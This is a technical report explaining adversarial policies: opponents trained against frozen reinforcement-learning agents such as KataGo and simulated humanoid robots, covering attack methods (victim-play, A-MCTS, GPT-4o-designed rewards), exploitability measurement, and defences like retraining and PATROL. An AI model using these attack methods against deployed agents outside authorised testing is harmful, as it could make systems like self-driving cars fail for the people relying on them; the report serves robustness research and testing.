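# Adversarial policies that beat strong AI agents without playing well

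## What an adversarial policy is and how to recognise one

An adversarial policy is a way of acting that defeats a particular AI agent by drawing it into blunders. The attacker need not be good at the task. The clearest case comes from the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural network that plays like a beginner but won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a free Go program stronger than any human professional. The network later played over 2,300 games in a month on a public Go server and settled at about 17 kyu, a novice's rank. One of the researchers, a Go novice, also beat it.

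Researchers have trained adversarial policies against Go programs, simulated robots and simulated vehicles, and human players have found similar weaknesses by hand in bots for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. This matters when testing an autonomous system against a learned opponent, because the opponent may win through a better plan or by exploiting a quirk of the system.

### Policies, training and freezing

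A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions based on what it observes. A Go program, for example, observes the board and chooses the next move. In modern agents, the policy is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The agent acts and receives a reward or a penalty, and training adjusts the network so that actions that led to reward become more likely.

In a competitive game the learner needs an opponent, and self-play provides one by having the agent play against current or past copies of itself. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes one of the simplest versions. One network controls both players in a browser war game, the winner receives +1 and the loser −1, and the network trains on both sides' moves. The method needs no human games, but the agent practises only against opponents that play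 much as it does.

When training ends, developers usually freeze the policy, so it no longer learns. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, who introduced this kind of attack in *Adversarial Policies* (2019), point out that freezing is standard practice in safety-critical systems. Engineers validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining cannot introduce new faults, but this also gives an attacker a fixed target.

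### How freezing turns two players into one

Gleave and colleagues describe the contest as a two-player Markov game, the usual mathematical model of two agents acting in a shared, changing environment. The game has a set of states $S$, action sets $A_\alpha$ for the attacker and $A_\nu$ for the victim, a transition function $T$, and reward functions $R_\alpha$ and $R_\nu$. At every step the players act, and $T$ gives the probability of each possible next state. The game is zero-sum when one player's gain is always the other's loss ($R_\alpha = -R_\nu$).

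While both players learn, each one's best choice shifts whenever the other changes. A frozen victim removes that difficulty. Its action in state $s$ now comes from fixed probabilities $\pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)$, and these fold into the transition function:

$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_\nu} \pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)\; T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$$

The result is a Markov decision process, a problem with one agent and a world whose rules don't change. The victim is now part of that world. The attacker has to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t R_\alpha$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ gives later rewards less weight. Even if it knows the rules of the game perfectly, it does not know $T_\alpha$, because it cannot see the victim's policy. Reinforcement learning can learn from the outcomes of play without an explicit model of the world, so a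 standard algorithm can mount the attack. In this arrangement, which Wang and colleagues call victim-play, the attacker plays repeatedly against the frozen victim, and only the attacker learns.

Studies differ in how much access they give the attacker. Gleave and colleagues allowed black-box access, in which the attacker can observe the victim's actions as often as it likes but nothing else. Wang and colleagues allowed gray-box access, in which the attacker can also query the victim's network on any position it chooses but cannot see the weights, the numbers inside the network. Anyone who can run a copy of the victim has at least gray-box access, and this is possible for every open-source program and many commercial ones.

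### Best response and exploitability

The perfect solution to the one-player problem is the best response to the victim, the policy that does as well as possible against that one opponent. Let $u(\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu)$ be the attacker's expected result, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and let $u^*$ be the attacker's result when both sides play optimally. The victim's exploitability is the difference:

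$$\text{expl}(\pi_\nu) = \max_{\pi_\alpha} u(\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu) - u^*$$

If the players swap sides between games, so that neither has a built-in advantage, $u^*$ is one half. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the formula that averages over the two seats, and explains that a score of zero means no opponent can do better than tie on average.

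A trained attacker gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because exploitability is a maximum over all possible policies and training produces just one of them. If the attacker wins 97% of its games, exploitability is at least 0.47, on a scale that ends at 0.5. A 10% win rate proves nothing, because there may be a better attacker that nobody has found.

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, measured how far a trained attacker's result can fall below an agent's true exploitability, using games where they could also calculate the exact value. Against an opponent that moves at random, their neural-network attacker recovered 94% of that value in Liar's Dice and 86% in Leduc, a toy version of poker. Against an opponent that always calls, in a much larger form of poker, it recovered 69%. These opponents are weak and have obvious faults, so the shortfall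 could well be larger when the fault is subtle.

The chess experiment by Timbers and colleagues is more worrying for a tester. The attacker learned to beat a chess program trained on 50,000 batches of data but failed against the same program at 100,000 batches or more. They believe the attacker never stumbled on a first win and so had nothing to learn from. If they are right, the failure reflects the limits of the attacker's search at least as much as the soundness of the program.

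Exact computation is still possible only in fairly small games. Rudolph and colleagues released code that does it in under two minutes for five games with millions of distinct situations each, but Go has around $10^{170}$ positions. For large games, researchers now routinely freeze the agent and train a new attacker against it. *NashPG* (2025) trains that attacker for 10,000 updates. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same procedure for the fighting game Street Fighter, where the attacker trains until it stops improving.

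Exploitability also doesn't distinguish a strong chess program with one losing line of play from a program that resigns on its first move, since a best response beats either of them every time. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest asking how hard the exploit is to learn. Wang and colleagues similarly report both the attacker's win rate and how much computation it used.

### What does not count as an adversarial policy

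Most research on attacking reinforcement-learning agents concerns a different threat, in which the attacker alters what the agent observes. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, lists such attacks among the most heavily studied. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes the current model of this threat. At each step, the attacker sees the true state and gives the agent a slightly falsified one, within a permitted distance $\varepsilon$. The attack doesn't change how the environment behaves, so all the damage comes from the agent choosing poor actions.

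An adversarial policy cannot tamper with the victim's sensors. The attacker moves its own stones or limbs, and the victim sees the true result. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian, who can step in front of a self-driving car's camera but cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. Not every paper uses the term this way. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "adversarial policies" for networks that compute a distortion and add it to the victim's input, which is sensor tampering.

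A win by a stronger player does not qualify either. Someone could beat KataGo by training a copy of it for longer or letting the copy search more deeply before each move, but Wang and colleagues call this a degenerate attack. They would also hesitate to use the word "attack" for a new training method that produced a better Go player with a fraction of the resources used to train KataGo, even though such a method would be important. The resulting player would beat everyone else too, and its win would not expose any particular fault in KataGo.

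Legitimate counter-strategies are harder to distinguish from non-strategic exploits. A counter-strategy beats the opponent's plan, so an expert using the same plan would suffer too. Paper beats rock no matter who throws it. Strategy games have looser versions of this pattern, such as an early raid that punishes a player who has spent everything on the economy. A non-strategic exploit depends on an error specific to the victim, and a competent player in the victim's place would easily counter it.

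### The three-player test

Wang and colleagues look for a non-transitive pattern among three players. The attacker beats the victim, the victim beats a baseline player, and the baseline player, in their case a human amateur, beats the attacker. Non-transitive means that nobody can rank the three so that the higher player always beats the lower. If the attacker were simply stronger than the victim, it would beat the baseline player too.

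The choice of baseline matters a great deal, because a loop alone cannot distinguish an exploit from a counter-strategy. Rock, paper and scissors form a loop, and three grandmasters with clashing styles might too. The Go result is telling because the third player is weak, and a plan that fails against amateurs is not plausibly a sophisticated answer to a superhuman opponent. Wang and colleagues also argue, following earlier work on the geometry of games, that games like Go become more transitive as skill rises. Loops that include a very strong player should then be rare, and one that also includes a novice points to a defect.

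*Reinforcement Learning* reports that human testers beat the Street Fighter agents rather consistently by holding a defensive posture and adding well-timed low kicks. This may be an exploit or sound play, and there is no baseline to tell which. Trying the same routine on an ordinary competent human would provide one.

### Why one rating number cannot express the pattern

Most claims about the strength of game-playing programs rest on Elo ratings, the system that chess and Go players use. Each player has one number, $r$, and the difference between two numbers gives the odds. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, write the predicted chance that player $i$ beats player $j$ as

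$$\hat{p}_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}$$

In an illustrative case, the victim beats an amateur in 99% of games, and the amateur beats the attacker in 99%. Odds of 99 to 1 correspond to a gap of about 800 Elo points, so the victim is rated about 1,600 points above the attacker. Multiplying the odds gives 9,801 to 1, so the attacker should beat the victim about once in 9,800 games. If it instead wins 97% of their games, the result is far from what the ratings predict.

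No adjustment of the three ratings can fix this. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that ratings can reproduce a set of results only if, for every trio of players, the log odds sum to zero around the loop. Here they are 4.60 for victim against amateur, 4.60 for amateur against attacker and 3.48 for attacker against victim, for a total of 12.67. If each pair plays equally often, the ratings that best fit all the results put the three players within ten points of one another.

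| Pairing | Illustrative result | Elo prediction from the first two results | Elo prediction fitted to all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim beats amateur | 99% | 99% | 50.7% |
| Amateur beats attacker | 99% | 99% | 50.7% |
| Attacker beats victim | 97% | 0.01% | 48.7% |

The fitted ratings imply that the three players are evenly matched, although every match between them is lopsided. The ratings also depend on who plays whom, which *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves is a general property of Elo in non-transitive games. If the attacker and the amateur each play only the victim, the attacker ends up about 1,400 points above the amateur, even though the amateur would beat it 99 times in 100.

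An Elo prediction can fail without the three players forming a loop. If the attacker won only 5% of its games against the victim, that would be nearly 500 times the predicted rate, but the victim would still rank above the amateur and the amateur above the attacker. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, separate the two conditions. Elo requires the log-odds to add up along a chain of players, which is stricter than requiring the players to have a consistent order. The three-player test checks whether the order itself breaks down.

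Such breakdowns occur even when nobody trains an attacker. Balduzzi and colleagues examined two versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and an independent program called Zen. The AlphaGo version with a network for judging positions beat the version with a network for proposing moves in 70% of games. The move-proposing version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the position-judging version in 60% of games. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings, while an extended rating that gives each player two more numbers to capture cyclic advantages predicted the right one in all three.

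Ordinary ratings are still useful for measuring how well an agent does against the opponents it usually meets. Straka and colleagues call their agent superhuman because it led the game's public ladder for ten weeks running, came first under every rating they recomputed and beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. These results are solid evidence of its strength against players on that ladder, but exploitability concerns the worst possible opponent, who may never have played there. Wang and colleagues also used Elo to place KataGo on the human scale. They chained together results between programs, explicitly assuming that ratings are transitive at high levels of play, and estimated roughly 4,500 points for KataGo with a moderate amount of search, against 3,845 for the best human. The assumption is reasonable for normal opponents. But if they had rated their own attacker the same way,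 through its losses to amateurs, they would have given it almost no chance against KataGo.

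## Simulated humanoid robots beaten by an opponent that falls over

Gleave and colleagues published the first demonstration of an adversarial policy in 2019, using contests between simulated robots. In the clearest case, a two-legged robot has to run past a blocker controlled by the attacker. The blocker drops to the ground and lies in a contorted position without trying to block, and the runner usually falls over although nothing has touched it.

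### The games, the victims and the attacker

Bansal and colleagues had built the games in 2018 in MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robotics research. Each robot observes the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints. Gleave and colleagues attacked victims in four of the games:

- In You Shall Not Pass, two humanoids start face to face. The runner wins by reaching a finish line behind the blocker, and the blocker wins by preventing this.
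- Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out. The kicker wins if the ball goes between the posts. Otherwise the goalkeeper wins, provided it has stayed close to the goal.
- Sumo Humans puts two humanoids in a round arena, and a player wins by still standing after its opponent has fallen.
- Sumo Ants is the same contest between four-legged robots.

In the original sumo rules, Bansal and colleagues declared a draw if a player fell before its opponent had touched it. Gleave and colleagues counted this as a loss, since a draw would have hidden the failure they were looking for.

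Bansal and colleagues had trained the eleven victim agents by self-play and released them publicly. Each had practised against randomly chosen older versions of its opponent for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps (rounds of observing and acting).

The attacker trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's total, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. It had black-box access to the victim and learned through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. Its only reward came at the end of a game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw, so nothing rewarded it for standing, running or blocking. Gleave and colleagues trained five attackers from different random starts against each victim and reported the win rate of the best one over 1,000 games.

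### What the attacker learned

In You Shall Not Pass, the best attacker won 86% of its games, while the normal blocker, which had trained alongside the runner, won 47%. The attacker in Kick and Defend also never stood up, but it beat the typical kicker more often than any ordinary goalkeeper did.

In Sumo Humans, a player that falls loses at once, so instead of lying down the attacker learned to kneel in a stable position in the centre of the arena. One victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88% of games. The attacker won 62% and 45% of games against the other two victims, which was worse than ordinary opponents did. It performed poorly in Sumo Ants.

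Gleave and colleagues tested whether any strange opponent would confuse these victims by running them against one that moved at random and one that applied no force to its joints. Both won less than 1% of their games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo. A humanoid that applies no force also collapses, so the runner in You Shall Not Pass could evidently cope with a body on the ground. It fell only when the body lay in the particular positions that the attacker had found. In Kick and Defend, however, the same two opponents won between 30% and 50% of games, so a win there is much weaker evidence of a clever attack.

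### Blinding the victim

An attacker lying on the ground might still win by getting in the runner's way. To test this, Gleave and colleagues hid the attacker's position from the runner. They left the runner's network unchanged but replaced its inputs for the opponent's position with fixed values from a typical starting position, so the runner always observed an opponent standing where blockers usually start. The same attacker and the same normal blocker then each played against this masked runner.

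| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Attacker | 86% | 1% |

Hiding the opponent's position from the runner makes it lose many more games against a normal blocker. Against the attacker, the same change takes the runner from losing 86% of games to winning 99%. If the attacker had been a physical obstacle, the masked runner would have hit it too. The attacker therefore wins through what the runner observes, which leads the runner's own network to choose losing actions.

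The masked runner is also the competent baseline player that the three-player test requires. It has the same body and running skill as the victim, and it beats the attacker almost every time. The four players form a loop in which the attacker beats the normal runner, the normal runner beats the normal blocker slightly more often than not, the normal blocker beats the masked runner, and the masked runner beats the attacker. Gleave and colleagues found this surprising in games that look transitive, since professional footballers and sumo wrestlers reliably beat amateurs. They also noted that an ideal reasoner could never do worse with more information, because it could ignore whatever did not help.

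The explanation fits some games better than others. In *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment by setting the victim's inputs about its opponent to zero. Against Gleave and colleagues' attack, the share of games that the victim won or drew rose from 48% to 97% in You Shall Not Pass and from 45% to 97% in Kick and Defend, but only from 65% to 68% in Sumo Humans. Kneeling in sumo seems to work mainly for a different reason. In *Imitating Opponent to Win*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2023) suggest that a kneeling opponent may be harder to knock over. If so, the sumo attacker's strategy was at least partly a sound way to wrestle under these rules.

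### Inside the victim's network

Masking shows which inputs cause the losses but not how the network processes them. To study this, Gleave and colleagues recorded the network's activations, the numbers its internal units output at each step. They fitted a statistical model to 20,000 steps of activations from games against one normal opponent, then used it to calculate the probability of activations from games against other opponents.

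The attacker induced the least probable activations in the victim. In Kick and Defend, these activations were also more scattered than those from games against a randomly moving opponent. But unfamiliar activations alone can't explain the attacker's success, because the random opponent induced activations that were only slightly more probable and hardly ever won in You Shall Not Pass. In Sumo Humans, other normal opponents induced activations as improbable as the random opponent did. The attacker must have found a particular kind of unfamiliar input that leads the victim to act badly, but the analysis doesn't show what distinguishes this kind from others.

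Gleave and colleagues also suspected that a victim is easier to attack when the attacker controls more of the victim's inputs. Image classifiers show a similar pattern. The victim observes 24 numbers describing the positions of the attacker's joints in Sumo Humans, but only 15 in Sumo Ants. As the researchers expected, the attack did much worse in Sumo Ants. This is weak evidence, because it compares only two bodies and a four-legged robot is also harder to topple.

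### Were the victims simply weak?

These victims were among the best self-play agents for such games in 2019, but far below human skill at running, football or sumo. A person would step around an opponent lying on the ground. On one view, the experiment exposed weaknesses in immature agents that better training would fix without any special defence.

The objection is strongest for Kick and Defend, where a motionless goalkeeper could win a third or more of its games. Guo and colleagues later found that their Kick and Defend victim won only 12% of games against an ordinary opponent. The runner in You Shall Not Pass was stronger, winning about half its games against a trained blocker and nearly all of them against random and motionless ones. Its failure was therefore narrow, and ordinary testing would have missed it. But experiments on these victims can't show whether much stronger agents have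 similar weaknesses, which is why the later attack on KataGo by Wang and colleagues matters.

### Attackers that aim at the victim

The 86% figure is less typical than it looks. In *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) trained the same attack from eight random starts and found an average win rate only just above 50% in You Shall Not Pass, about the same as the normal blocker's. A real attacker can train many times and keep the best result, so the best run is a fair measure of the danger. A tester can therefore conclude very little from one failed training run.

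Wu and colleagues blamed the plain use of PPO, an algorithm that was not designed to exploit a particular opponent and gives the attacker little guidance about where the victim is weak. Their attacker trains two extra networks as it plays. One imitates the victim's policy and the other predicts what the victim will observe next. With both, the attacker can estimate how a change in its own behaviour would change the victim's next observation and action. The training objective then gains an extra term:

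$$L = L_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda_t \left( \lVert \hat{a}_\nu - a_\nu \rVert_1 - \lVert \hat{o}_\nu - o_\nu \rVert_1 \right)$$

Here $o_\nu$ and $a_\nu$ are the victim's actual next observation and action, and $\hat{o}_\nu$ and $\hat{a}_\nu$ are those predicted for the attacker's altered behaviour. The term rewards small changes in what the victim observes that produce large changes in what it does. A technique for explaining neural networks estimates how much the victim's action depends on the attacker's position, and the weight $\lambda_t$ rises when that dependence is strong.

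The average win rate in You Shall Not Pass rose from about 50% to about 60%, and the attacker reached 50% after 11 million steps instead of 20 million. The gain came from the timing of the extra term. With a fixed weight, the attacker did no better than the original method, and with a randomly generated weight, its win rate fell to about 40%. In a simulated version of the video game Pong, the win rate rose from 90% to 100%. The method requires more access than the original, because the attacker needs the victim's observations as well as its actions.

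Guo and colleagues changed the goal itself. Many games are not strictly zero-sum, because both players may lose points for a draw or earn points along the way. In the strategy game StarCraft II, an attacker can collect such points without hurting its opponent much. Their attacker therefore maximises the difference between the two players' expected rewards,

$$\max_{\pi_\alpha} \left( V_\alpha - V_\nu \right),$$

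where $V_\alpha$ is the attacker's expected reward and $V_\nu$ the victim's. It has to know the victim's reward at each step. In a strictly zero-sum game $V_\nu = -V_\alpha$, so the new goal is just twice the old one and brings no advantage.

The attacker's win rate in StarCraft II rose from 31% to 98%, and the victim's share of wins and draws in You Shall Not Pass fell from 48% to 26%. However, the StarCraft attacker may no longer be an adversarial policy in this report's sense. Blinding the victim raised its share of wins and draws only from 2% to 24%, whereas the same blinded victim won or drew 98% of games against the original attack. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign of a stronger attack, but it could equally mean that their attacker had learned to play StarCraft II better, since most of its wins did not depend on what the victim saw of it.

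In Sumo Ants, the attacker exploited a flaw in the rules used for the experiment, which gave a draw to a player that fell from the arena without having touched its opponent. The attacker learned to jump to the ground and avoided defeat in about 88% of games. Blinding the victim made no difference. The trick would work against any victim, however well trained, so the remedy is to change the rule.

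Bui and colleagues also trained a network to imitate the victim, but trained it to work against the attacker as well. They report better results than the earlier attacks in the same four games. In sumo, their attacker knelt more steadily on both knees and dodged the victim's charges, which again looks rather like competent wrestling.

### Letting a language model write the reward

Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to design the attacker's reward. The model receives a description of the game and its variables and writes four candidate reward functions as code. An attacker trains briefly on each. A second copy of the model compares the training records and picks the best candidate, which the first copy uses as the starting point for four new ones. The search needed four rounds and 32 calls to the model.

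After training on the chosen reward, the attacker learns to concentrate on critical moments, when replacing the victim's action with a random one would hurt the victim most. A separate network searches for these moments. During them, the attacker earns an extra reward for small changes in the victim's observation that cause large changes in the victim's action, much as in Wu and colleagues' method. In You Shall Not Pass, forcing the victim to act randomly at the chosen moments raised its failure rate from 52% to 79%, while the same number of random actions at arbitrary moments raised it only to 57%.

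The table gives the attacker's win rates with the win-only reward of Gleave and colleagues, the reward difference of Guo and colleagues, and the language model's reward.

| Game | Win-only reward | Reward difference | Reward difference plus critical moments | Language model's reward | Language model's reward plus critical moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo Humans | 37% | 51% | 59% | 60% | 65% |
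| You Shall Not Pass | 51% | 74% | 79% | 80% | 85% |
| Kick and Defend | 68% | 80% | 86% | 87% | 91% |

The complete method beats the reward difference by 11 to 14 points, but about half of that comes from the critical moments, which help every method. When the older attack uses them too, the language model adds 5 or 6 points. The 85% in You Shall Not Pass only matches the best run from 2019. In practice, the new attack is more dependable and needs no expert to design its reward. Jiang and colleagues found larger improvements in simulated driving.

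These higher win rates also need careful interpretation, because an attacker trained on the reward that GPT-4o wrote for sumo may win more by wrestling better rather than by using a more precise exploit. That reward favors keeping the torso high and upright, controlling the ring and unbalancing the opponent, which is a fair description of good sumo. The win rate alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but repeating the masking experiment would help.

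To keep attackers' play sensible, *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) requires the attacker's policy to be a best response to some policy, which the training is free to choose. This rules out pure sabotage in cooperative games, where a partner could otherwise ruin the shared result by refusing to play. In a zero-sum game, however, the rule excludes very little, because lying on the ground may well be the best response to a runner that falls over when its opponent does this.

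### Retraining the victim

Gleave and colleagues tried to repair the victim in You Shall Not Pass, the runner, by training it further against the attacker that beat it. When the runner trained only against the attacker, the attacker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against a normal blocker. Mixing in games against the normal blocker largely prevented this, though that blocker still won 57% of games, up from 48%.

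They then froze the retrained runners and repeated the attack. The new attackers won at least as often as the first one had, and they also beat the original runner. They won by lying flat and tripping the runner, whereas the first attacker had made it fall without contact. Gleave and colleagues found this somewhat promising, because retraining seemed to have stopped attacks that work purely by confusing the victim. They suggested training against a large and growing pool of opponents, an approach that *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) takes up.

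Later experiments confirmed that the mix of opponents used in retraining matters. Wu and colleagues retrained the runner only against their attacker. It then beat the attacker more than 95% of the time but won 16% of games against a normal blocker. Guo and colleagues retrained their runner against a mixture of the attacker and a normal opponent. It then won 93% of games against the attacker, and its win rate against a normal opponent was 59%, compared with 60% before retraining.

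The strength of the attack used for retraining also matters. In StarCraft II, a victim that Guo and colleagues retrained against the 2019 attack won or drew 87% of games against it but only 4% against their own attack. A victim retrained against their attack won or drew 89% of games against it and 99% against the 2019 attack. A developer who retrains against a weak attack and tests with the same one would greatly overestimate how well the agent resists stronger attacks.

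### Aiming for an equilibrium

Repeating the cycle of attack and retraining may never produce a safe policy. *PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) explains why using matching pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails, and the victim wins if the coins match, while the attacker wins if they differ. If the victim favours tails, the attacker's best response is to play heads every time. The victim then retrains to always play heads, the attacker switches to tails, the victim follows, and the attacker goes back to heads. Each player beats the opponent it has just trained against, but neither learns that choosing each side half the time is safe. In You Shall Not Pass, Pong and StarCraft II, retraining also failed to settle within ten rounds.

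PATROL, the training method that they propose instead, aims for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither player can gain by changing its own. If $V$ is the first player's expected reward and stars mark the equilibrium policies, then for any other policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$

$$V(\pi_1, \pi_2^*) \le V(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*) \le V(\pi_1^*, \pi_2).$$

The right-hand inequality guarantees the first player at least its equilibrium reward against any policy $\pi_2$ an attacker finds. To approach the equilibrium, PATROL trains several pairs of players at once and updates each player against the strongest opponent from the other pairs. Most of the experiments used two pairs, and training took about 1.8 times as long as ordinary self-play.

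The guarantee only sets a minimum, which can be low. You Shall Not Pass favours one side, and the PATROL player on the weaker side won only 24% of games against its PATROL opponent. In a version of the game with extra rewards, the 2021 reward-difference attack won 71% of games against a PATROL player on that side and 77% against a self-play victim. The difference is only six points, but there may have been little left to exploit, because a good ordinary player on the stronger side would do at least as well as the attacker did against PATROL. Attackers trained against PATROL players also no longer did anything strange, which fits this reading.

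PATROL players lost less often than self-play players under both the 2019 attack and Wu and colleagues' attack in most of the six games tested, with no clear difference in Sumo Ants. The agents that Bansal and colleagues had released won only 12% to 32% of their games against PATROL players in the three humanoid contests. This supports the objection that the original victims were weak. Better training both strengthened the players and removed the most obvious exploits.

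The proof assumes a two-player zero-sum game in which both sides move at once, smooth rewards, and enough pairs of players. It does not cover turn-based games such as Go. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gets around the proof by attacking through a third agent that is neither the victim's partner nor its opponent. In that paper, PATROL was effective with one attacker and one victim in a zero-sum game, but its theory does not extend to settings with more parties.

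Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) reach a similar guarantee in a different way in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*. They prove that, under mild conditions, adversarial training converges to the most robust policy if the two sides learn at suitably different speeds. They also consider attackers that only partly control their agent, and point out that earlier attacks, which can leave a robot writhing on the ground, may be easy to detect.

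Researchers have since extended similar ideas from contests to ordinary robot control. *Keep on Going* (2025) trains a humanoid's movement policy against a learned attacker that tries to make it fail. As in Guo and colleagues' attack, the attacker maximises the difference between its own expected reward and the robot's. The paper's reason for this is that a strictly zero-sum attacker may stop improving, which leaves the robot robust only against weak attacks.

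Work from 2026 suggests that better self-play helps but does not remove the problem. *GARIP* (2026) keeps a learning agent close to a running average of its earlier policies, then freezes it and trains a new attacker against it. The method made agents harder to exploit in games where ordinary self-play cycles between strategies, such as matching pennies. In games where it did not cycle, the agent trained by ordinary self-play was already the hardest to exploit, and the new attacker won 25% of games against it. In the Street Fighter experiments, *Reinforcement Learning* compared an agent trained without a learning opponent with agents trained against a growing population of rivals. Almost all the population-trained agents were harder to exploit, but newly trained attackers could still do so.

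## The first attack on KataGo: winning through a premature pass

In the first version of their paper *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues tried the same kind of attack on KataGo, a much stronger victim than the simulated robots. Their attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, a trick they largely set aside in later versions. The pass ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules that computers use. Many Go players replied that KataGo had really won those games.

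### The rules that matter here

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, and the stones never move. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group. A player captures an opposing group by occupying every empty point next to it, and then removes its stones from the board. The aim is to control more of the board than the opponent.

A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, each player then gets one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty intersection that only their stones surround. White also gets komi, a bonus for moving second, which was 6.5 points in these experiments.

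Most Go games end with a few dead stones on the board, which sit inside enemy territory and cannot avoid capture. Human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them without playing out the capture. That agreement takes judgment, so computer Go normally uses the Tromp-Taylor rules, which treat every stone still on the board as alive. Under these rules, an empty area counts for a player only if it touches no enemy stone. One dead stone left inside a large territory can therefore stop every empty point connected to it from counting, so the player who is ahead has to capture such stones before passing.

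### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo's neural network has two main branches, called the policy network and the value network. The policy network gives each legal move a probability, and the value network estimates the chance of winning from the current position. KataGo normally combines both outputs in a Monte Carlo tree search, but it can also play "without search", using the policy network alone.

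The search builds a tree of possible continuations, adding one position at a time. When it is KataGo's turn in position $x$, the search steps to the next position $c$ with the highest value of

$$\bar{V}(c) + \alpha\, \hat{\pi}(c)\, \frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

Here $\bar{V}(c)$ is the average value estimate over the positions examined from $c$ onwards, $\hat{\pi}(c)$ is the policy's probability for the move, and $S$ is the number of positions examined so far from a given point. The first term favours moves with high value estimates so far, the second favours moves with a high policy probability that the search has seldom tried, and the constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. At the opponent's turn, the search uses a mirror-image formula to pick the reply that looks worst for KataGo. Once the search has used all its visits, KataGo usually plays the move it has examined most.

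With few visits, the search barely explores moves that the policy gives a low probability. If the opponent's pass is one of these moves, the search may never check what happens when both players pass.

KataGo learned by self-play. Its policy network was trained to predict which moves the search would choose, and its value network to predict who would win. Other outputs, such as a forecast of which player will own each point, only speed up learning. Wang and colleagues estimated that the network without search plays like a weak professional, at about 2,740 Elo, and that KataGo becomes superhuman beyond about 128 visits per move.

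### Training an attacker

The attack reuses KataGo's own training program with a different opponent. It repeats four steps:

1. The attacker plays games against a frozen victim, searching 600 visits per move.
2. It keeps only the positions where it was its own turn, because it should learn to exploit the victim and not to imitate it.
3. Training moves the attacker's policy towards the moves its search preferred, and its value estimates towards the actual results.
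4. Once the attacker wins more than half its games, a stronger version of the victim takes over.

Wang and colleagues also had to change the search. Ordinary search predicts the opponent's replies with the searcher's own network, which makes sense in self-play because the opponent is a copy of the searcher. An attacker that searched this way would predict that the victim avoids any trap the attacker's own network could detect. Their adversarial Monte Carlo tree search (A-MCTS) instead predicts the victim's replies with the victim's network, so the attack needs gray-box access.

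In the sampling variant, A-MCTS-S, the search samples each victim move from the victim's policy, $c \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid x)$. On the attacker's turns, it uses nearly the same formula as KataGo. Sampling is a very good model of a victim that plays without search. The only mismatch is that KataGo averages its policy over rotated and reflected copies of the board, and a refinement called A-MCTS-S++ adds this averaging.

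Sampling underestimates the strength of a victim that searches. The recursive variant, A-MCTS-R, therefore runs the victim's full search at every victim turn in the attacker's tree. This predicts the victim's moves much better but takes far more computation. An attacker with 200 visits needs about 6,500 network evaluations per move against a victim with 64 visits. Wang and colleagues included A-MCTS-R mainly to measure how much an attacker could gain from predicting the victim accurately.

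The attacker's network was small, using about a fiftieth as much computation per position as KataGo's, and it started from random weights. Gray-box access rules out copying the victim's weights, and a random start also makes the attacker more likely to find a weakness than to become a better Go player. But a random player loses almost every game to a strong one, which may be why Timbers and colleagues' chess attacker failed. Wang and colleagues trained their attacker on KataGo's extra targets, such as who owns each point, so that it could learn even from lost games. They also used KataGo's full published training history to start the attacker against an older, smaller network and work through six versions up to the strongest, which they call Latest.

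An earlier method by Timbers and colleagues, approximate best response, also used the victim's policy inside the attacker's search. Wang and colleagues report that it won 90% of its Go games against a replica of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, when the replica played without search, and 65% when the replica had 800 visits. The KataGo attack adds the recursive search and a curriculum that runs through a victim's training history. Wang and colleagues wrote that their method was not a major conceptual breakthrough and that the results were striking largely because the attack was so simple.

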